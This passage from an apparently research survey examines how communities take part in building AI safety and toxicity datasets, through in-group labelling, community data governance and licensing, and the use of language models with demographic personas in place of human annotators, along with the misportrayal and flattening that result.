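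The researchers acknowledge that the process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. Participants did not have to agree, and they did not write the rules. Outside experts checked whether the rules matched what participants had said. A further legal and human rights review found tensions with some rules. The researchers left the ruleset unchanged but argue that expert judgement should sometimes override a community's preferences. They also leave open how developers should use the rules.

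### Governing the data

Tattle, the Indian organisation behind Uli, tried to go further. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, followed two of its later projects from April to December 2024. One of the three researchers took part in the work, so the paper is partly an insider's account.

In one project, members of four feminist media organisations expanded a list of slurs to more than 650 entries in four languages. They added "profession" as a category because some slurs against women also demean sex work. In the other, 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, helped write Hindi prompts for testing whether chatbots are safe. They worked in groups, where some described real cases and others wrote the prompts. Tattle limited the workshops to one 90-minute session a week and offered counselling.

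Tattle paid these contributors about $13.50 an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate in India, and later shared out the rest of the budget. Even if all 23 had attended all six workshops, their pay would have totalled only about $4,200, or $2 for each of the planned 2,000 prompts. Staff time and counselling cost extra. Tattle still expected funders to consider the method too expensive for a larger dataset.

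Shared control proved harder to achieve than fair pay. Tattle had to decide whether social media companies should get the slur list for free, and whether contributors should share any income from it. Most interviewees left these decisions to Tattle. Some journalists had faced physical violence and did not see online abuse as their biggest problem. Many contributors would have let platforms use the data for free if it helped women and queer people even slightly. Only one pressed for more control. Contributors can choose to leave these decisions to Tattle, but Tattle can't then claim that they approved each later use.

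*Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, November 2026) describes a project in which three disability organisations made such decisions themselves. The organisations, which represent people with dwarfism or vision impairments, each assembled 400 photographs to improve how AI image generators depict their members. They had reason to fear misuse, because people have used image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content.

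The researchers explained copyright to the organisations and gave them clauses based on Creative Commons licences, which they could combine and rewrite. The organisations used these to state which uses they permitted, which industries they restricted and how users should portray disabled people. One project lead in each organisation made the final decisions about its dataset, and two of the three leads belonged to the disability community concerned. The researchers had already asked the organisations, in their agreement, to release the data openly, so the organisations could set the conditions of use but had less freedom to refuse. The organisations also worried about how to detect and stop violations. A small charity would struggle to find out which companies had trained on its photographs.

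Other projects use different forms of control. *Wikibench* (2024) lets Wikipedia editors select and label data for testing AI tools on their own site, record their disagreements and change the process. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) uses licence income from a set of isiXhosa speech recordings to collect more. *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of online gender-based abuse from Africa and the Levant, relies on terms of use. Its makers left out posts that exposed private information, and users must agree not to train harmful generative models on the rest. Such terms can protect survivors without giving them a say in later decisions. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues called for community-owned test sets that no single vendor controls, but the projects closest to that idea mostly deal with other kinds of data.

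### Three ways of standing in for a community

An annotator or a dataset can represent a community in three senses. *Resemblance* means that the answers match those the group as a whole would give. *Knowledge* means that the answers draw on what members understand, such as which insults are friendly. *Authority* means that the person or organisation providing the answers has the right to speak for the members, because the members chose them or can at least object and be heard.

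Knowing a community's norms, reflecting its opinions and having authority to speak for it are different things. Carla may know how queer people tease each other, yet answer differently from most of them, and nobody has appointed her to speak for them. A survey of 1,000 queer people could describe the group's opinions much better than she can, but the respondents would not have agreed to any decision a platform based on the results.

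| Degree of involvement | Resemblance | Knowledge | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling: *ModelCitizens* | possible with many well-chosen people, weak with three | some, but only in the form of ratings | none |
| Supplying examples: Felkner and colleagues, Arora and colleagues, Muhammad and colleagues | weak, given how they recruited | strong | little |
| Discussing rules: Bergman and colleagues | weak, with 9 to 12 people per group | strong, because people give reasons | little |
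| Governing data: Choksi and colleagues | unnecessary | depends on who decides | strongest, if members can hold the deciders to account |

More involvement is therefore not better for every purpose. A developer who wants to know what share of Muslims would object to a remark should survey a large sample of Muslims rather than meet with a few community leaders. Such a meeting is necessary, however, when the developer wants permission to use a community's data.

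### In-group labels as the standard

*ModelCitizens* argues that in-group labels should be the gold standard for toxicity. Group members' reactions are direct evidence of whether a remark harms them, while anyone else has to guess. Outsiders overestimate harm in some cases and underestimate it in others, which makes their labels hard to correct. A dataset labelled by ordinary crowd workers also reflects the judgments of a particular set of people, usually one that nobody chose openly.

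This is a good reason to ask members, but a weak one for treating the labels of three members as final. An alpha between 0.30 and 0.47 indicates a lot of disagreement within each group, and a different panel would often have produced a different label. Having more in-group annotators per text and keeping their individual answers would help. Who settles disputes also matters. For *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) selected 20 annotators from 412 applicants for their range of sexualities, ethnicities and genders, then paired people who differed as much as possible. But whenever a pair disagreed, the researchers chose the label themselves.

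In-group membership is also hard to define. *ModelCitizens* used Prolific's records to decide who counted as a member, and the resulting groups were uneven. The Jewish annotators were 90% male, and 93% of those representing women were Christian. One of the statements about Muslims tells women not to wear a hijab because it is a symbol of oppression. Two-thirds of the Muslim annotators were men, so a panel could easily be mostly men, whom the statement does not address. Muslim women are the obvious people to ask, but narrowing the group further leaves fewer annotators to recruit.

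The in-group standard also leaves out people who are not targets but whose posts a filter might remove. Suppose a Black man writes to a friend in African American English (AAE) and uses "bitch" casually. The in-group for this post would be women, including those who don't know the dialect. Their answers are the best evidence of whether the word offends women, but they may misread what the writer meant, and his community would have no say. To decide whether to remove a post, a platform needs answers from both communities and a rule for what to do when those answers conflict.

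Asking the targets of abuse to label it adds to their burden. Participants in the Uli discussions described fatigue from reading hate speech, and the project then needed activists to read thousands of posts to build a filter against it. Limited sessions, counselling and good pay reduce the strain, and so does asking in-group annotators only about texts that need their knowledge. Denton and colleagues also point out that paid annotators tend to assume that whoever set the task knows best, and try to give the answer that person wants. When in-group annotators do this, the team loses the knowledge it recruited them for.

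Even careful consultation may change very little. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) warns that participation can become exploitative without pay, clear intentions or a lasting relationship. Tattle paid its contributors well and invited some of them back, and they had a real influence on its Hindi prompts. They argued, for instance, that the category "sex-related crimes" should focus on sexual violence. But the prompts were for a benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, and the version released in late 2024 still calls the category "sex-related crimes".

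## Using language models in place of human annotators

Activists had to read thousands of abusive posts to label the Uli dataset, and the budget allowed only one label for most of them. A language model could label the same posts in hours without distressing anyone. In the simplest version, a developer gives the model a text and a question and stores its answer as the label. *ToxiREX* did this with GPT-4o for 125,000 comments. In persona prompting, the developer also tells the model to answer as a member of a given demographic group would. For the comment "Us queers said this would happen, you clowns", the prompt might begin "You are a queer woman", in the hope of getting Carla's judgement without recruiting her.

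### Why the practice spread

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 13 papers and technical reports and three commercial products that proposed replacing human participants with language models. Fourteen of the 16 mention speed or scale, and eight mention cost. According to one, a model's labels cost about a thirtieth as much as crowd workers' labels. Six mention protecting people from harm. For example, a model could provoke chatbots into toxic replies, which Anthropic had paid crowd workers to do.

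Eight proposals also mention demographic diversity. This is a much more ambitious aim than saving money, which only requires a model to label as well as an ordinary crowd worker. To add diversity, a model has to reproduce the differences in how groups label, including groups that researchers find hard to recruit.

### What a good imitation has to match

In the earlier example, 30% of queer annotators and 45% of other annotators called the invented comment toxic. If a model always answers "not toxic" when it is prompted to answer as a queer annotator, it gives the group's most common answer but leaves out the 30% who disagree. If it instead answers "toxic" 30% of the time for every persona, it reproduces the split among queer annotators but not the difference between them and other annotators.

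Averages can hide such failures. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give the example of a Reddit comment attacking religious men who want to control women's bodies. Four men rated its offensiveness 2, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the women disagreed much more. The researchers therefore compare whole distributions:

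similarity = 1 − (average number of steps that ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other) / 4

Changing the men's ratings to match the women's takes four steps across four people, an average of one step per person, so the similarity is 0.75. When the researchers told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer as a woman, it gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%, although only two of the four women had chosen that answer.

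### Labelling without a persona

Different language models, like different human annotators, can label the same item differently. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), five models, two from OpenAI and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, labelled answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, the safety dataset that ranks helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. At that rate, switching models could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels in a dataset of 30,000 items.

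The models' labels conflicted about as often as people's do, since the human annotators of BeaverTails disagreed on 18% of their safe-or-unsafe labels across all its subjects. The dataset has no detailed labelling guidelines, so the models had to interpret "unsafe" without them, and a written policy might have reduced their disagreement. Models from the same family also disagreed, so a developer can't assume that a newer version will give the same labels as the old one.

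A model without a persona also matches some people's ratings better than others'. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models on 7,210 tweets, Reddit comments and emails that 971 people had rated for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness. Most of the models came closest to white annotators, and all came closest to college-educated ones. In models tuned to follow instructions, as chatbots are, the similarity was on average 0.047 higher for white than for Black annotators, which is equivalent to moving nearly a fifth of the ratings by one step. Most of this gap remained after the researchers allowed for the smaller number of Black annotators per text. The models matched men and women about equally well.

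### Adding a demographic profile

Persona prompting, which adds the annotator's profile to the prompt, is meant to correct this imbalance. In the same experiment, it improved the match for 10 of 11 base models (those without instruction tuning). Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it improved the match for five, worsened it for five and made no difference for two.

The harm was greatest for ratings of offensiveness. The table shows the results for instruction-tuned models, with ratings converted to a 0–1 scale. An accurate persona would have the same number in both columns.

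| Group | How far the group's real ratings were from the overall average | How far the profile moved the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average annotator did, but the models rated them as noticeably more offensive when told to answer as women. Black annotators did rate the comments as more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference. Adding a profile reduced the similarity between the models' ratings and the annotators' by 0.074 for Black annotators, 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women. The more a profile raised a model's ratings, the more the similarity fell, which suggests that the models already rated the comments as too offensive without a profile.

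Profiles sometimes improved the models' ratings by accident. The models underestimated how polite the emails were, and most profiles raised the models' ratings, bringing them closer to those of all annotator groups. The Asian profile also raised them, even though Asian annotators had rated the emails as less polite than average.

These results have some limits. With about six ratings per text, a minority group's "distribution" is often the opinion of one or two people. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, so they were not the strongest available. However, while larger instruction-tuned models matched people better overall, they gained no more from a profile than small ones did.

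Even an accurate demographic profile of an annotator would often add little. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, found that annotators' demographics explained about 8% of the variation in labels for sexist tweets, and that the tweet's content mattered far more. Giving GPT-4o and Llama personas often failed to bring their labels closer to the human ones, and sometimes made them worse.

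The wording of the persona also affects a model's answers. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared instructions such as "You are a Hispanic woman" with an imitation interview and with names such as "Ms. Garcia". Interviews and names led to fewer stereotypes and a closer match with survey answers. Although every instruction was in English, up to 10.5% of the self-descriptions and social media profiles that models wrote for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups.

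### Swapping and combining identities

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, measured how much a model's answers change when every trait in its persona changes. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, answered questions from Pew's national surveys of Americans using personas with two traits each, such as a race and a religion. Naming the right group instead of another brought the model's predicted answers closer to that group's real answers by 0.004 on average, while the total error was about 0.37. The improvement was therefore less than 2% of the error, or 3.9% in a version tuned for chat. On one question, Americans under 30 and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the model's answers for them differed by 1.7.

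Mistral's internal components contained more information about these groups than its output reflected. In some of them, groups with similar opinions had similar representations. The correlation was strong for combinations of age and political party (about 0.6) and weakest for combinations of race and religion (0.2 to 0.3). Results for combinations that included race also depended more on how the prompt was worded. A simple predictor using one of these components came 21–31% closer to the survey answers than the model's own output. The average of *other* groups' real answers to the same question came closer still, even though it used no information about the group in question.

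A model given a persona with several traits may also use only some of them. One wave of a Pew survey contains only about thirty Black Republicans, whereas a model could supposedly simulate a thousand. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tests whether eight models use both traits by comparing their errors for the combined persona with their errors for each trait alone. Suppose a model overestimates support for a policy by 10 points when it plays a Black person and underestimates it by 6 when it plays a Republican. If it uses both traits, it should overestimate support among Black Republicans by about 4 points. If it overestimates support by 10 points instead, it is probably using only race.

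A single trait explained the errors better than the sum of both in 75–82% of cases. Because of random variation, this figure would be about 40% even for a model that combined traits perfectly, and about 84% for one that always dropped a trait. It was 79% for GPT-5.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models tested. With three traits, the sum of all three was the best explanation in at most 10% of cases, compared with 67% for a model that combined them perfectly. Telling a model to use both identities, or to reason step by step, didn't help.

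The models also tended to drop the wrong traits. They kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its real influence on opinion justified, and gender 12.5 points more often. GPT-4o-mini mostly dropped minority identities, such as Black, Hispanic or Jewish, and kept "white" too often.

Real groups turned out to be much simpler. Their answers were close to the sum of their parts:

share of group AB ≈ share of A + share of B − share of everyone

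If 40% of all annotators, 30% of queer annotators and 50% of annotators over 60 call a comment toxic, the estimate for queer annotators over 60 is 40%. Applied to real survey data for the single groups, this formula put about 6% of respondents in the wrong answer category. GPT-4o-mini, playing the combined persona, misplaced 24%. A team that lacks annotators from a small intersection of groups may therefore get better estimates by applying the formula to data from the single groups than by simulating the missing annotators with a model.

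Both Pew studies cover political and social opinions rather than toxicity labels. Neither study tested sexual orientation, nor did Occhipinti and colleagues, so we can't tell from these results how well a model would imitate Carla.

### Misportrayal and flattening

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, predicted some of these failures from how models learn. People seldom state their race or gender when they write online, and text that mentions a group may well come from an outsider. A model asked to speak as a member of a group could therefore repeat what outsiders think members would say, which the researchers call misportrayal.

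One study recruited 3,200 Americans and covered 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions as if they were members of these groups. The researchers then measured whether each model's text was closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

On the question of what it is like to have a given identity in America, each identity had 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The models' answers were significantly closer to those of the outsiders in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see crowds at the border. The models may misportray white people for a different reason, since white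 people rarely mention their own race and others do.

The results were better for toxicity. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found no misportrayal by race when participants and models explained whether they found three messages toxic. Identity made little difference to people's or models' answers on this narrower task. The researchers accept that models may be permissible replacements for people in some labelling jobs that would otherwise cost too much. Three messages are too few to show that models understand reclaimed slurs or teasing between friends.

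Flattening, the loss of variety within a group, was more widespread. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. In 100 attempts at a question, GPT-4 typically used only about three of the five possible ratings. When models wrote as a non-binary person, they often wrote about the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Non-binary participants gave more varied accounts. One used both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who counts as non-binary. Increasing GPT-4's randomness made its answers incoherent before they became as varied as people's.

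Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, found something similar in hate speech labels. They gave Llama 2 personas based on the six people who labelled the tweets about Brexit and immigration, three of whom were Muslim immigrants. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35 among the people and between 0.58 and 0.81 among the personas. The comparison is flawed, however, because a prompt they print has the model judge whether a tweet expresses hate *towards Brexit*, not whether it is hate speech.

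Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for the most likely text. That explanation is incomplete, because a model that minimised the training loss perfectly would give minority answers at the right rate, as with the 70–30 split between two chatbot answers. Later training is a more likely cause. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly models spread their probability over the five ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. Base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models averaged 0.27.

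Flattening may also depend on how researchers prompt the model. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had models divide 1,000 imaginary respondents between the possible answers, and the results were more spread out than real opinion. A developer who wants the range of views in a group could ask for percentages instead of asking one persona many times, but would still have to check the percentages against real people's answers.

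### Where models can do better than people

A language model can estimate a group's average opinion well even if it imitates individual people poorly. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that models can predict a subgroup's overall opinion better than its own members can, mainly because a model's estimates vary less than individual people's. They also argue that the conditions necessary for this are common.

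The invented comment shows how this works. The true share of queer annotators who call it toxic is 30%. A panel of n queer annotators estimates that share with a typical error of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / n)

which is 46 percentage points for one person and about 15 for nine. A model that is always 15 points off therefore does as well as a panel of nine, at a fraction of the cost. But a model that ignored the persona and gave the 45% that is correct for everyone else would be exactly 15 points off. It could match or beat most real annotation panels on this measure while containing no information about how queer people differ. A panel's random errors also tend to cancel out over thousands of comments, whereas a model's consistent error remains.

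Training on real answers is a more direct way to improve a model. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, point out that most such training treats each person's single recorded answer as correct. If someone would choose answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, a model that always predicts A looks as accurate as one that predicts the true odds. They asked 193 people 100 survey questions and had them divide balls among the possible answers to show how likely they were to give each one.

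The training data for the model, a small Qwen, had only one answer per person and question. The method replaces that answer with the mix of answers similar people gave to the same question. On average, this brought the model's predicted probabilities 31% closer to people's than ordinary training did. Other distance measures improved by 46% to 78%. The questions were not about toxicity. The method also still needs answers from many real people, so it gets more out of a human survey but doesn't replace it.

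Models may be most useful for choosing which texts people should review. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human annotators on labelling tasks from 14 published papers. In addition, 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts each. Where human annotators agreed less with each other, they also agreed less with the models. The models agreed with the other human annotators more than the crowd workers did, and the crowd workers disagreed more with each other on texts that divided the models. A team could therefore have several models label everything and send the texts they disagree on to people. It should also send a random sample of the rest, because people would otherwise never see mistakes that all the models share, such as flagging a reclaimed slur.

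Oesterling and colleagues used language models to examine existing human labels. For each of the 123 annotators of DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, they derived simple rules that predict the person's labels from the content of a conversation. The rules showed that some annotators had judged the whole conversation instead of only the chatbot's reply, as the task required. Others had considered it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of rejecting a harmful claim, a case the instructions didn't settle. A dataset's creators could correct the misunderstanding and write a rule for the unclear case, which would be better than outvoting both sets of annotators.

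Pilot studies are another reasonable use. A team can test its questions on a model, fix the ambiguous ones, and then spend its budget on people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson object less to this than to replacing participants, because people still provide the final answers. They also found that demographic personas are unnecessary when the aim is only to get a wide range of responses. Random personas with hobbies and pets produced at least as much variety, without inviting stereotypes about race or gender.

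### Problems that better models would not solve

Better models should reduce many of the errors described in this section. GPT-5.5's predictions of survey answers had about a third less error than GPT-4o-mini's, even though it dropped traits just as often. Developers could train models on text from authors with known backgrounds, preserve more variety during instruction tuning, and retrain as opinions and slurs change. Agnew and colleagues class inaccuracy, outdated values and poor coverage of minority views as practical obstacles of this kind.

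They consider the conflict with inclusion different. In their account, participation means that people's interests shape a project and that people gain some power over it. Human participants can withhold their data, leave, complain or report an unethical project to a regulator or journalist. Replacing them with a simulation transfers these powers to the developer. The proposals to simulate women and racial minorities for the sake of diversity would therefore exclude the people they were meant to include, even if the simulation were accurate.

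How much this objection matters depends on how much power the people had. An anonymous crowd worker who labels comments for a few cents can quit or complain, but has almost no say in what the labels are for. Replacing that worker takes away income and a small chance to object. The disability organisations set the terms for using their photographs, so replacing them would defeat the purpose of the project. Of the three ways of standing in for a community, a model might achieve resemblance and even some knowledge, but it has no authority because nobody in the community has given it any.

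Agnew and colleagues also argue that researchers interpret people's answers by imagining themselves in the same position. If an alien clicked on one of two website designs, researchers would not know whether the click expressed a preference, and they face a similar uncertainty with a model's answers. This uncertainty matters most when researchers want to understand *why* people object to a comment. If they only want to predict how many people will object, they can check the model's accuracy without knowing what goes on inside it.

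But that check requires people. When a new slur appears or a community reclaims an old one, a developer can't know whether a model's answers are still right without asking some of the community's members. With a better model, developers might need to ask fewer people, but they would still need to ask some. Agnew and colleagues suggest asking participants whether they want a substitute at all, and letting them monitor and correct it if they do. Some people might gladly let a model read the abuse while they keep control of the rules.

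### Crowd workers who use language models

Researchers who recruit people to answer questions can no longer be sure that people wrote the answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers in language technology and related fields who had views on or experience of collecting free-text answers from crowds. Of these, 44% reported signs of language models in their data. Nearly all of that group had expected it, but half were unsure what precautions to take.

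This figure is a share of researchers, so it doesn't show how much of any dataset came from a model. Model use was most often detected through a distinctive writing style or unusually fast completion, but these checks can miss careful users and wrongly flag people who write quickly or formally. Some teams try to prevent model use instead. For the comparison on tasks from 14 papers, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and used several checks for bots.

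Crowd workers who are paid per task have a reason to let a language model do the work. The risk is most obvious for written answers, such as rules of thumb about social norms, accounts of harmful stereotypes and reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another. Model use is harder to detect in toxicity labels, because a single click has no writing style. If workers do use a model, several apparently independent annotators may all be submitting the same model's opinion, and their high agreement will look like quality. If a developer then tests that model against their labels, it will appear to match human judgement very well because the labels came from the model itself.
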